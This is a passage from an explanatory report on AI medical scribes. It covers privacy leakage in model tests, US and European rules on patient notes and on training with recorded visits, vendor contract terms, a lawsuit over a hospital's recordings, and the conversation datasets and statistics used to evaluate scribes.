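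### What newer models might do

Chim and colleagues chose their models in late 2024, and nobody appears to have published the same kind of test on 2026 models. Their transcripts were also tidier than those of real visits, their prompts were not those of any commercial product, and the test covered only information about other people. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a scribe on sale today would perform.

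Tests of newer models on other tasks suggest that the problem persists. *Capable but Careless* (2026) had 15 computer-operating AI agents run everyday errands for a user. Twelve disclosed something inappropriate in more than half of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 13.7%, and it rarely refused a task. In *CI-Work* (2026), which simulated office work, models broke the norms of the setting in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, the model that University Hospital Bonn runs, had the lowest rate. *Capable but Careless* found only a weak link between how often an agent finished its task and how often it leaked information, so choosing a capable model isn't a reliable safeguard.

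Training may work better than instructions. *MedPriv-Bench* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on clinical questions about patients whose records contained planted sensitive facts. Privacy prompts helped some models much more than others. Fine-tuning a small medical model, Med42-v2-8B, cut its leakage rate from 72.8% to 38.9% and improved its answers. The leakage rates are much higher than in the note-writing test partly because the researchers wrote questions that a model could answer better by using the sensitive facts. Their definition of a leak is also debatable. For example, they count an answer about a hospital discharge that mentions the patient lives in a car and has no fridge for injections, which a nurse arranging the discharge would need to know.

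### Psychotherapy notes

US law lets therapists keep sensitive material in separate notes. The July 2026 text of the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, defines psychotherapy notes as a mental health professional's notes on the conversation in a counselling session, kept apart from the rest of the record. A clinic almost always needs the patient's written authorisation to use or disclose them. The few exceptions include use by the therapist who wrote them for treatment, and use by the clinic to train its own staff or to defend itself if the patient sues. Patients have no right under HIPAA to see these notes.

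Most of what a scribe writes falls outside this protection. The definition excludes medication, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, test results, and any summary of the diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan, prognosis or progress, which together make up most of a SOAP note. A therapist who types their own notes might put a patient's account of an affair in the private file and "relationship stress" in the record. A scribe that drafts one note from the whole session mixes the two, and the therapist has to separate them. Maria's family doctor can't use the private file, because the rule covers only mental health professionals.

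The definition includes notes "in any medium", so a therapist could argue that it also covers a transcript stored separately. But none of the exceptions mentions outside companies, so a clinic might then need written authorisation to let a scribe company handle the transcript, rather than the spoken agreement many clinics rely on.

### Patients who read their own notes

Patients increasingly read their notes online. Federal information-blocking rules forbid providers and makers of record software from withholding electronic health information without good reason. *Are nursing, pharmacy, or other professions’ clinical notes included* explains that the rules have covered clinical notes in full since October 2022, whichever profession wrote them. Psychotherapy notes are exempt. According to the American College of Physicians' *Things to Know about Information Blocking*, whoever withholds information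 must prove that an exception applies. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that a federal rule of October 2026 postponed further decisions on information blocking. These duties therefore stand for now.

Unsigned drafts are generally not for release unless someone has used them to make decisions about care, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The doctor's last easy chance to remove private details is therefore before signing the note.

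After that, the grounds for withholding a note are narrow. A clinician can withhold information that concerns only the patient if they expect sharing it to endanger someone's life or physical safety. If the information refers to another person, expecting substantial harm to that person is enough, and *In which patient access cases does the Preventing Harm Exception recognize* counts emotional and psychological harm. A licensed professional must judge each case individually, and HIPAA lets the patient have a refusal reviewed.

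None of this matters much when Maria reads about her brother, since she told the doctor about him herself. A remark by someone else is harder to handle. If her husband stays behind while the scribe is still running and says that she has been drinking, the draft may report this under his name, and Maria could read it that evening. HIPAA lets a clinic withhold information that a relative gave under a promise of confidentiality if access would probably reveal the source, but the doctor has to notice the line to use that exception.

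Doctors also add details to the note after the patient has left. One Toronto doctor described typing an instruction for the scribe to record that the patient had "very significant health anxiety". Another wrote down a worrying description of a breast lump that the doctor would never have said to the patient. An American patient with online access to the note might read either comment.

A parent with access to a child's patient account may also read the note. HIPAA usually lets parents act for a child, but not for care that the law allows a minor to consent to alone. If a teenager comes in about a sprained ankle and then asks about contraception, the AI scribe may put both in a single note, and the clinic has to split the note before the parent opens it.

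Patients can also share their notes. The HIPAA rule of November 2026 provides for free transfers of records to health apps, according to Pennic. If Maria sends a year of notes to an app that tracks her blood pressure, the app also receives anything in them about her brother.

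## Using recorded visits to train models

Once the doctor signs the note, Maria's recording has served its original purpose, but it is still valuable to the scribe company. Engineers can train a model on the transcript paired with the signed note, and the doctor's corrections show them where the draft was wrong. Training doesn't help treat Maria's chest pain, so it is a secondary use of her data and needs its own legal basis.

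### Five routes under HIPAA

A company that wants to train a product on Maria's visit has to find a route under HIPAA that covers training:

| Route | What it requires | What the developer may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Individual authorisation | Maria's signature on a form that states the data, the recipient and the purpose | Whatever the form covers, including audio |
| Research waiver | Approval from a review board | Whatever the board approves, possibly with names |
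| Limited data set | A data use agreement, and a purpose of research, public health or health care operations | Records without names and other direct identifiers, but with dates, ages and towns |
| Health care operations | A purpose that belongs to the clinic itself | Identifiable data, as far as the purpose needs it |
| De-identified data | Removal of identifying details by one of HIPAA's two accepted methods | Everything that remains, for any lawful purpose |

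An authorisation gives patients the most control. It has to be in writing, so the spoken "yes" that many clinics rely on for recording isn't enough. A clinic generally can't refuse to treat a patient who won't sign. Patients can revoke the authorisation later, but that doesn't undo training that has already happened. The drawback for developers is the labour of explaining the form to each patient.

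Researchers can use a recorded visit without asking the patient's permission if a review board grants a waiver. The board must find that the project poses no more than a minimal risk to privacy and that researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver. The project must also be research, meaning a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A university study of how AI scribes handle chest pain would qualify, but a company would find it harder to argue that tuning its next release is research.

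The limited data set suits transcripts better than audio. A transcript could keep Maria's town but not the name of the packing plant, because the list of banned identifiers includes employers' names. The list also includes voice prints. Lawyers could argue about whether an ordinary voice recording is a voice print, and a cautious hospital would assume that it is.

A clinic's own quality checks count as health care operations, so a hospital can test its AI scribe on its own recordings and can probably fine-tune a model for its own doctors. The law firm Foley & Lardner warns that a vendor needs "a strong case" that training or improving its product counts as the provider's operations, and otherwise needs patients' authorisation. That case is difficult to make when the vendor sells the improved model to hundreds of other hospitals.

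### The contract clause that permits de-identification

De-identified data are the easiest for a vendor to use because HIPAA no longer applies to them. But removing the identifiers is itself a use of protected health information, so a vendor acting as a business associate may de-identify recorded visits for training only if its contract permits it.

Abridge's standard *Business Associate Agreement*, posted on its website, lets the company use protected health information "for purposes of de-identification" and sets no limit on what it does with the de-identified data. Commure, another scribe company, has a contract that allows it to use or disclose de-identified data "for any reason not prohibited by applicable law", though an outside firm must do the de-identifying and Commure may not hold the codes that would reverse it. A hospital can ask for stricter terms. Carlisle Medical's *Business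 Associate Agreement*, which does not concern a scribe, forbids de-identification without the provider's written consent.

Under a clause like Abridge's, Maria agrees to the recording and the clinic sends it to the company, which strips out the identifiers. HIPAA then stops applying, and nobody has to tell her about the training. Darius Tahir, a reporter at KFF Health News, says companies may improve their software this way without informing patients, and that patients who ask may not get a clear answer.

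Foley & Lardner write that vendors often fail to strictly follow either of HIPAA's two methods for removing identifiers, in which case the data remain protected and training on them may violate HIPAA. They advise clinics to ask which method the vendor used, what evidence it has on the risk of re-identification, and who the expert was if it relied on one.

### What vendors' own terms allow

Patients cannot easily find out whether their recorded visits are used to train models. Abridge (2025) excludes patient data from its privacy policy and refers patients to their healthcare provider's privacy notice, since it processes the data for providers "solely on their instruction". Its terms for individual clinicians, last updated in November 2025, make the clinician solely responsible for the patient's consent. They also give the company a permanent licence to use whatever clinicians upload for any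 purpose that its privacy policy and laws such as HIPAA allow.

The standard Abridge contract also weakens the duty to return or destroy patient data when the relationship ends. The clinic agrees in advance that doing so will not be feasible except in limited circumstances, apparently because some patients also use the company's own app. Large hospitals usually negotiate their own contracts, and this clause is worth removing.

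Microsoft's published descriptions of its training data don't quite match. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* describes the data for improving models as "deidentified or pseudonymized", but, as described earlier, the company says elsewhere that it trains only on anonymised data. The difference matters, particularly in Europe, because pseudonymised data replace the patient's name with a code, and someone may still hold the key linking the two. According to an unofficial copy of Microsoft's privacy white paper, human annotators may help prepare the anonymised sets. If a patient withdraws consent, the clinic can have any data still linked to that patient erased, but Microsoft keeps the anonymised data it has already made.

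Microsoft's product terms make the customer solely responsible for consent, and Microsoft can demand evidence that everyone recorded has consented. The terms also forbid customers to use data from Dragon Copilot to train a competing product. A hospital that later builds its own scribe might therefore be unable to train it on the drafts from its own patients' visits, while Microsoft can train on an anonymised version of those drafts.

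Heidi, a scribe company popular with GPs, tells clinicians that it uses none of their data to train its AI. This is a marketing claim that a clinic should get into its contract, but it suggests that a vendor can sell a scribe without training on its customers' visits.

### The suit against Dayton Children's Hospital

WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reported on 27 November that a mother had sued the Ohio hospital in federal court. Suing as Jane Doe, she accuses the hospital of recording her children's visits with Abridge without meaningful informed consent. According to Van Alstin, she has two children who have received care there, including mental health care, and she says nobody told her the tool was running. She also alleges that the recordings went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products, and that when the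 hospital did ask parents for consent, it didn't always mention the training. She wants damages and an order to stop the hospital from using the tool.

The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Van Alstin writes that the case has class-action status, but WHIO reports only that the mother filed it as a class action, and judges normally decide much later whether a case can proceed as one. The size of any class is also uncertain. According to the complaint, Abridge was in all of the hospital's clinics by May 2025, but a local news report from around that time said about a quarter of providers were using it.

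HIPAA doesn't let patients sue, so the mother must rely on other laws. Recording law may not help much because Ohio requires only one party's consent to record a conversation. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that patients can sue a hospital for disclosing their medical information without authorisation, which may be more useful to her. The hospital would presumably answer that Abridge is its contractor.

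Abridge's published terms are consistent with either side's account. If the company had a clause like the one in its standard contract and removed the identifiers properly, HIPAA probably allowed the training even if no parent knew of it. If its engineers used identifiable recordings of children to improve a product for other customers, that would be hard to reconcile with processing data only on the hospital's instruction. The terms also make the hospital responsible for obtaining any consent, which helps explain why it is in court.

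### Purpose limitation and research under the GDPR

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for a specified purpose and not to use them later in ways incompatible with that purpose. Whether a new use is compatible depends on how close it is to the original purpose, what people would expect, how sensitive the data are, what the consequences might be and which safeguards apply. Most of these factors weigh against training a commercial product on a patient's conversation about chest pain and addiction in the family.

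The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research, which it presumes to be compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply safeguards such as pseudonymisation. Research by companies can qualify, explicitly so under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. But researchers who use health data must also meet one of the conditions in Article 9, usually either the patient's explicit consent or an EU or national law that permits the research. National laws differ, so a project may go ahead without consent in one country but not in another. In England, the duty of confidentiality also applies, and researchers who want identifiable records without consent generally need special approval under the NHS Act 2006.

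Ireland is among the stricter countries. Its Health Research Regulations of 2018 require explicit consent by default, but a national committee can waive this requirement when the public interest clearly outweighs the need for consent.

### Nine patients in Galway

At Galway University Hospital, Urquhart, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, tested whether three AI systems could summarise a patient's stay in intensive care. The team removed the identifiers from the notes, and a doctor also obtained informed consent from each patient. The study covered 11 stays by 9 patients. Urquhart and colleagues write that European studies are often small because the GDPR mandates individual consent. That overstates the GDPR, which has the research provisions described above, but individual consent is the default in Ireland.

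The researchers used five stays to write the prompts and the other six for the test. GPT-4 captured 41.5% of the events that doctors had listed as important, and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 captured 16.5%. Because there were only six test stays and results varied widely between them, the true figure for GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 57%. The sample was also skewed because only adults with the capacity to consent could take part. This excluded patients who never became well enough to be asked, and their notes may be the hardest to summarise.

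Six cases say even less about rare errors. If a fault affects a share p of patients, the chance that a test of n patients misses it entirely is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A test of six cases has about a 5% chance of missing a fault that affects 39% of patients. To have the same chance of missing a fault that affects one patient in 100, a hospital needs about 300 cases, and for one in 1,000 it needs about 3,000. A scribe that omits a drug allergy once in 500 visits would almost certainly pass a test the size of the Galway study.

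Consent was probably not the only reason the number was small, since this was a pilot and doctors had to score every summary by hand. The study also used written notes, whereas a study of recorded visits would need agreement from everyone whose voice was recorded.

### What has changed in Europe since

On 4 September 2025, in EDPS v SRB, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on when pseudonymised data are still personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told the people concerned. It considered the coded comments personal data because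 the SRB could still link them to their authors. A lower court had disagreed, saying the EDPS should have considered whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

The Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data in the hands of a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying the people they describe. But the organisation that collected the data must still tell those people who will receive their data, because that duty depends on whether the organisation itself can identify them at the time of collection. The court sent the case back to the lower court.

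If Maria's clinic were in Dublin and gave a university a transcript with a code instead of her name, the transcript would still be personal data for the clinic, which would have to tell her about the university. It might also be personal data for the university, depending on what else it contained, since her age, job and town could still identify her. Using a code would help the scribe company least, because it made the recording and could match the transcript to her as long as it kept the audio or the appointment details.

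In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change because they thought it would narrow the definition of personal data too much.

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since 26 March 2025, could change more for researchers. Its rules on secondary use will not apply to most kinds of data until 26 March 2029, and to a few, such as genetic data, until 2031. Once the rules take effect, a researcher or company can apply to a national health data access body for a permit, and hospitals must supply the data it covers. Permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms for healthcare. Patients can opt out without giving a reason, but nobody has to ask them individually. Under these rules, the Galway researchers could have applied for data from hundreds of stays, including those of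 patients who were never well enough to sign a form.

Permit holders will have to work inside a secure computing environment, using anonymised data where possible and pseudonymised data otherwise. They may take out only results that contain no personal data, and regulators will have to judge case by case whether a trained model meets that condition. The regulation may also not help much with AI scribes, because it covers data from electronic health records, and a hospital that deletes its audio after two weeks can supply only the signed note. Until 2029, researchers depend on the national rules.

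### Should patients have to agree?

The case for asking patients before training models on their visits is that they confide in a doctor to get help. *Beyond human ears* argues that people who describe a health problem may not expect anyone to use their words to train algorithms or develop commercial products, and that doing so without consent could erode trust, especially in communities with a history of medical exploitation. People who lose trust may hold back with their doctors, as many in the New York survey said they would on sensitive subjects.

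In surveys, most people accept some secondary use of their data, but acceptance depends heavily on who benefits. Kim and colleagues (2019) asked 1,246 patients at two Californian academic health systems about sharing their records for research. About 4% declined to share with researchers at their own institution, 28% with other non-profit institutions and 47% with for-profit ones. In a 2016 survey for the British research charity Wellcome, 61% would rather let companies use health data than lose the benefits of the research, while 25% would not. Both surveys predate today's scribes and did not cover recordings. The New York survey was about scribes, and most of its patients did not want the company to have their data at all.

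Patients who feel bypassed may withdraw their data. In 2021 the British government planned to collect GP records from across England for research and planning. Doctors and campaigners objected that patients had heard little about it. More than a million people opted out of secondary use of their records in a single month, which also removed those records from unrelated research, and the government postponed the scheme.

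The argument against strict consent rules is that poorly tested scribes also harm patients. Qwen3-235B, for example, did less than half as well on real therapy sessions as on role-played consultations, so a hospital that tested it only on actors would have greatly overestimated it. Some speech recognisers also make more mistakes with Black patients, and developers need enough recordings of those patients to find and fix the problem. If a group makes up 5% of visits, a random sample needs about 6,000 recordings to include 300 from that group.

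Rules that favour deletion make it harder to train models on recorded visits. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on scribes, cites NHS Scotland's position that patient data from sessions should be "automatically deleted" unless there is a legal or operational need to keep them. Keeping recordings may also benefit patients. According to *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, deletion can erase a patient's account in their own words, which doctors might otherwise ignore or play down. The same article acknowledges that keeping the patient's words creates security risks, and legal risks if the transcript contradicts the note.

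The safety argument for using recorded visits is much stronger for testing than for training. A hospital can test a scribe on a few thousand of its own recordings without giving the vendor any new rights, since HIPAA's operations route and NHS England's allowance for monitoring can both permit this. The safety argument doesn't show that a vendor needs to train on every visit without telling anyone.

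Asking permission to train is also less of a barrier for a large vendor than it was in the Galway study. The Irish doctors had to approach each patient for a one-off project, whereas a clinic with a scribe already asks patients about recording and could add a separate question about training, with a form for those who agree. If only 10% of the million patients a year in the earlier example signed, the vendor would still have 100,000 recordings a year.

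The patients who consent to having their visits used for training would not be typical. Patients who talk about addiction, abuse or their immigration status would probably refuse more often, and a model trained without their visits might write worse notes for them. A hospital should therefore test the model on a random sample of all its visits, including those of patients who refused to let the vendor train on theirs.

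## The conversation datasets open to researchers

A scribe company can train and test on its customers' visits if its contracts allow it. A university group without such customers has to use data that others have released. Most of the released collections are small, and they use simulated visits because these don't expose real patients' information. Researchers can also apply for access to a few hundred recordings of real visits.

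### What exists and who can use it

Yim, Fu and colleagues (2023) released *Aci-bench*, a set of 207 simulated visits paired with clinical notes that has become a standard test for note-writing models. The material came from marketing demonstrations, and several team members worked at Microsoft or its subsidiary Nuance. A doctor and a volunteer acted out 112 of the visits from a list of symptoms. Medical experts wrote the other 95 as scripts, including some in which the doctor speaks commands to a virtual assistant.

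Another public collection, MTS-Dialog, has 1,701 short exchanges that health professionals wrote from sections of de-identified notes. They average 142 tokens, compared with 1,302 for an ACI-Bench visit, so the whole collection contains slightly less conversation than ACI-Bench's 207 visits. PriMock57 has 57 mock remote consultations, with audio, between doctors and people playing patients. The largest public set of acted English interviews has 272 interviews in the format of a medical school examination, with about 52 hours of audio.

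Recordings of real visits are harder to find. *The 'One in a Million' study* (Jepson, Salisbury and colleagues, 2017) recorded 327 consultations with 23 GPs in the west of England, and 300 patients agreed to let other researchers use theirs. The team also collected what the doctors typed into the record for most of these visits, so the archive has the paired conversations and notes needed to test an AI scribe. *Observer* (Johnson, Alasaly and colleagues, 2025) filmed primary care visits at the University of Pennsylvania and had 110 by October 2025, each with a checked transcript and the doctor's note. The team hopes to reach 200 by the end of 2026. *ASCRIBE* (Kalantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues, 2026) released the newest collection, ThaiClinicBench, in October 2026. It contains 44 visits to a Thai clinic, with notes by the doctors.

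*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 conversation datasets found through a search, including a set of 156 acted consultations from the Indian company Eka Care. The list omits Observer and the One in a Million archive, so some researchers who need data from real visits may not know where to apply.

| Collection | Size | Origin | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
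| MTS-Dialog | 1,701 excerpts | Health professionals wrote them from notes | Public |
| Practice interviews | 272 | Physicians and medical students | Public |
| ACI-Bench | 207 visits | Acted or scripted | Public |
| Eka Care | 156 consultations | Clinicians, with colleagues as patients | Public |
| PriMock57 | 57 consultations | Doctors, with others playing patients | Public |
| One in a Million | 300 consultations | Real visits to English GPs | NHS ethics committee and a university committee must approve |
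| Observer | 110 visits | Real US primary care | Verified researchers |
| ThaiClinicBench | 44 visits | Real Thai outpatients | Controlled, for research |
| Nuance | About 802,000 pairs | Real visits and notes | Closed |
| EMR.AI | 9,875 pairs | Doctors' dictations and notes | Closed |
| Abridge | 6,862 pairs | Conversations, with notes written from them | Closed |
| 3M | 1,342 pairs | Conversations, with one section of the note | Closed |
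| Augmedix | 500 pairs | Real visits and notes | Closed |

The company figures come from Yim and colleagues' comparison, which draws on papers from 2018 to 2021, so they are minimums. Abridge's 6,862 pairs date from 2020, before Sharp or Kaiser adopted its scribe. EMR.AI's collection is less useful than its size suggests because each item is one doctor dictating, not a conversation.

Large vendors have plenty of conversations. Nuance alone had nearly 3,900 conversation-note pairs for every visit in ACI-Bench. Outside researchers have few, and recording more is slow. The Observer team approached 210 patients to record 100 visits and gave participants a $50 gift card. At that rate, recording 400 visits would mean approaching about 840 patients.

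A small clinic can test a scribe on its own recorded visits, but it lacks reference notes, and a clinician has to write each one carefully. If each takes ten minutes, 400 notes take about 67 hours.

### What a test with 40 notes can show

ACI-Bench's 207 visits comprise 67 for training, 20 for tuning and 120 for testing, and the test visits come in three sets of 40. Suppose reviewers compare two scribes on 40 visits and prefer each scribe's note half the time. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n notes is

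1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 40, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.079, or about 15 points, so the true preference rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. At 65%, doctors would prefer one scribe nearly twice as often as the other, and a hospital would want to know that before buying.

| Notes compared | Margin around a 50% result |
|---|---|
| 40 (one ACI-Bench test set) | 15 points |
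| 120 (all three test sets) | 9 points |
| 384 | 5 points |
| 1,067 | 3 points |

In *MedSynth*, Rezaie Mianroodi, Rezaie and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this size, fine-tuning the same model on two mixtures of training data and comparing the resulting notes. A jury of three language models preferred one version in 24 of 40 cases (60%). Three medical professionals, deciding by majority, split 20 to 20. The researchers took this as rough agreement because the professionals had cast 65 of their 120 individual votes for the version the jury preferred. But three votes on the same note don't count as three separate notes, and splits of 24 to 16 and 20 to 20 could both easily occur if the versions were equally good.

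Samples are even smaller when a study concerns a particular group of patients. *WATCH-SS* used Observer's recordings to test software that detects cognitive impairment from speech. Of 74 patients aged 50 or over, 14 had a recorded impairment, and two of those had a kind unsuitable for the test. The remaining 12 were compared with 12 unimpaired patients, for a total of 24 people.

### Test notes in the training data

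Anyone has been able to download ACI-Bench's test transcripts and reference notes since 2023. Companies rarely disclose exactly what they train on, so outsiders can't rule out that a recent model was trained on them, which would make the test of little use for that model.

Researchers also combine the public collections into new ones. *Speech-to-SOAP* (2026) describes a model whose developers combined ACI-Bench, MTS-Dialog, PriMock57 and two synthetic sets into 18,795 conversations and published the combined set. *AgenticSum* (2026) relies partly on a set of 1,473 conversations from the website Hugging Face that merges MTS-Dialog with another collection and adds new SOAP summaries. If a combined set includes the official test conversations, a developer who trains on it and then reports an ACI-Bench or MTS-Dialog score may unknowingly be testing on training data.

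A milder problem arises when only the style carries over. Rezaie Mianroodi and colleagues showed a language model a sample note from ACI-Bench's training set each time it wrote a synthetic note, but kept the test notes out. Even so, a model that has learned ACI-Bench's layout and phrasing will do better on a test in the same style, and it loses this advantage at a hospital with a different template.

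Contamination could partly explain why Qwen3-235B did so much better on ACI-Bench than on the real therapy sessions described earlier. The model came out almost two years after the benchmark, so its training data may have included it. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the difference comes from memorization. The risk is lower for Observer and the One in a Million archive, because web crawlers can't collect data that requires an application.

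### Reference notes that a model helped to write

An automatic system drafted the reference notes for ACI-Bench, and experts checked and rewrote them. Annotators marked anything in a note that had no basis in the conversation, such as an invented blood pressure reading, so that software could delete it. This avoids penalizing models for omitting information that isn't in the transcript, but it makes the test easier than summarizing real visits. In ACI-Bench, 95% of the note sentences match something in the conversation, compared with 84% in the real visits that Yim and colleagues examined.

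Reference notes based on a scribe's own drafts are a bigger problem. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) describes how the telehealth company Included Health evaluated its scribe on real visits by comparing each draft with the version the clinician submitted. The company required clinicians to review and edit every draft, and it treated the submitted version as correct. If a draft leaves out Maria's poor sleep and the doctor doesn't notice, the omission is in both versions and the comparison misses it. The method measures how much doctors change the drafts, which also depends on how tired they are.

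Even when doctors wrote the reference notes, models can influence the scoring. Kalantavanich and colleagues scored completeness by counting how many facts from the visit appeared in the draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the facts, and one of the systems tested was a later Gemini model. They checked this kind of fact extraction against physicians' lists and found substantial agreement. Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *EXPERTLONGBENCH*, used GPT-4o to turn the reference notes for 100 existing conversations into a checklist of 29 items and then to grade the notes of 11 models, including its own. A check found the checklists more than 90% faithful and complete, and Gemini's grades closely matched GPT-4o's. This match makes a bias towards OpenAI's models less likely, but both models' grades could still differ from a doctor's.

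### How acted visits differ from real ones

Acted visits are shorter and more to the point than real ones. Yim and colleagues compared 20 visits from ACI-Bench with 163 real family medicine visits from a private collection. The real conversations averaged 1,505 tokens and the acted ones 1,203. Only 34% of the sentences in the real transcripts contributed to the note, compared with 49% in ACI-Bench. A scribe therefore has to ignore more of what it hears in a real visit, including remarks like Maria's about her brother.

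*Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) compares how people talk in real outpatient visits in Telugu, a language of southern India, with how they talk in Eka Care's acted Hindi consultations and the two American collections.

| | Real Indian visits | Acted Indian visits | ACI-Bench and MTS-Dialog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's words for each word from the patient | 0.79 | 0.89 | about 2 |
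| Doctor's turns that interrupt the patient | 23% | 12% | about 0% |
| Doctor's turns that are directive | 58% | 62% | 18–20% |
| Patient's answers that run beyond the question | 59% | 48% | 22–24% |
| Patient's turns that accept what the doctor said without a question | 72% | 64% | 18–21% |

The acted Indian visits resemble the real ones but are tidier, with half as many interruptions. Patients in the real visits were also less sure of their answers, and software writing a clinical note has to preserve that uncertainty when a patient says "maybe three or four days".

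The comparison has several weaknesses. GPT-5.1 did most of the labelling, and people checked only ten conversations per language, although their labels agreed well with the model's. The real and acted Indian visits were in different languages, so acting may not account for the whole difference. The researchers found no openly available recordings of real American visits, so the figures can't separate American manners from the effect of a script. MTS-Dialog could hardly contain interruptions, because its conversations were typed rather than spoken. Someone with access to Observer could now compare real American visits with the scripted ones.

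Acted recordings are also quiet. In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added background noise to the 272 practice interviews, then transcribed each version with Whisper and used Qwen3-235B to write a structured summary. GPT-5.2 compared each summary with a physician-corrected list of facts and marked it unsafe if it contained any serious error.

| Condition | Word error rate | Unsafe summaries |
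|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 16.5% | 13.6% |
| Mild steady noise, such as an office or traffic | 17.3% | 27.2% |
| Strong steady noise | 20.6% | 40.4% |
| Strong background speech | 54.7% | 91.5% |

Mild noise added less than one point to the word error rate but doubled the number of unsafe summaries. A few of the extra errors were in words that carried the meaning. The software dropped "don't" from one patient's statement that they did not see a circular rash, and in another example it changed "two hours" of intense pain to "two days". A hospital that checks only the word error rate would miss this. The real effect may be smaller, because the researchers added the noise after recording, and people in a noisy room speak up or repeat themselves. Background speech is more worrying, because a scribe in a shared bay or a busy emergency department can pick up another patient's symptoms.

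Few studies have scored the same scribe on acted and real visits. The clearest comparison is the one with therapy sessions, where Qwen3-235B's score fell by more than 40 points. In speech recognition, Whisper's error rate was 16.5% on the clean interviews, compared with 72% and 75% on the home healthcare recordings described at the start. The recordings were different, and the version of Whisper may have been too, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

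Tests of products on sale have the same limitation. *One note in three* (2026) counts errors in notes from three deployed scribes, one of which averaged about 0.45 errors per note. All the consultations were simulated or scripted for testing, and all were in English, so the rate in ordinary clinics could well be higher. The researchers also had no clinicians' notes on the same consultations, so they could not tell whether doctors would have made fewer mistakes.

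### Missing languages

Most people who speak a language other than English have no public dataset for testing AI summaries in their language. In the Bednarczyk review of clinical summarising, 26 of the 30 studies used English text. The largest conversation collections that Jaiswal and colleagues found are Chinese, and one has 3.4 million exchanges. However, these are typed messages from medical websites, with no interruptions and no audio to transcribe.

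For India, the same survey found only one collection of real recordings, 162 files from psychiatric consultations in English, Hindi and Kannada. Its owners have not released it. Translating ACI-Bench would not fill the gap. A typical Indian consultation lasts about two minutes, compared with 18 in richer countries, and drug brand names differ. Patients often mix English with a regional language within a sentence. Relatives commonly speak for the patient, which makes it harder for the software to work out who has the symptom.

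Companies have deployed AI scribes in India using data that isn't open to researchers. Jaiswal and colleagues interviewed staff at four organisations, each of which had built its own private data. One had collected speech in more than 50 languages. Two reported that their products were in use at about 2,500 and 1,100 sites. The organisations also measured success differently. One tracked mainly cost and speed, and another tracked the share of important medical words that the software recognised. A third had found that an AI grader missed dosages and drug names. Hospitals therefore can't compare the products' results, even if every company reports honestly. The sample is small, and the organisations reported the figures themselves.

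Small collections are appearing elsewhere. *DocTalkBN* (2026) presents telemedicine conversations in Bengali, a language whose earlier resources were mostly text or scripts. ThaiClinicBench lets a Thai hospital test an AI scribe on real local speech, but it has only 44 visits, so results have a margin of error of about 15 points. The Thai company behind it keeps another 400 visits private.

People who speak a minority language in a rich country are also missing. Jepson and colleagues excluded patients who were not fluent in English because they could not be sure of their continuing consent. The Observer team contacted three patients whose main language wasn't English, and two took part. In Singapore, Tan and colleagues studied a scribe that supports five languages, including Tamil and Cantonese, but the consultations they observed were only in English, Mandarin and Malay.

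### Hospital records and commercial models

Researchers who can't get conversations often use hospital records instead, especially MIMIC, the intensive care data used in half of the studies in the Bednarczyk review. MIMIC-IV, the current version, covers about 250,000 patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2022. One dataset drawn from it pairs 279,033 notes with summaries of the hospital stay, according to *AgenticSum*. That dataset can teach a model how doctors write, but not how to find the facts in a conversation.

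MIMIC is free, but according to *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (2026), researchers must complete training in human-subjects research and sign an agreement with PhysioNet, the website that distributes the data. They may not try to identify anyone, share the data or use them for anything except research. The paper also reports that the hospital removed the identifying details that HIPAA lists and that its review board waived individual consent.

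The ban on sharing MIMIC data also covers data that researchers derive from it. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* uses 324 test sessions built from MIMIC records, which have to be released through PhysioNet under the same conditions. Anyone who wants to repeat such a study must apply for access separately.

Commercial language models made this rule harder to follow. A researcher who pastes a MIMIC note into ChatGPT, or sends it through a company's ordinary programming interface, gives it to a firm that has not signed the agreement and whose staff may read it when they look for misuse. In 2023 PhysioNet told users that this breached their agreement. It accepted some cloud services, such as Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, if the researcher opted out of human review. The records no longer contained patients' names, but the hospital had shared them without asking patients,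 on the understanding that only trained, named people would handle them.

It is unclear how often researchers broke the rule. Six studies in the Bednarczyk review used outside services, five of them through OpenAI's own interface, but at least one of those five worked with invented patients. Papers now tend to address the issue directly. For example, *CARE* (2026) states that only credentialed users handled the restricted records and ran the experiments.

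The rule affects which models researchers can compare. Only groups with a suitable cloud contract can test the strongest closed models on MIMIC, and the rest have to run open-weight models on their own computers. Observer checks applicants through a process modelled on MIMIC's. If its terms on outside services are also similar, a small university team could obtain recordings of real visits but be unable to use them to test the commercial scribes in its local hospitals.

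## Removing identities from transcripts and audio

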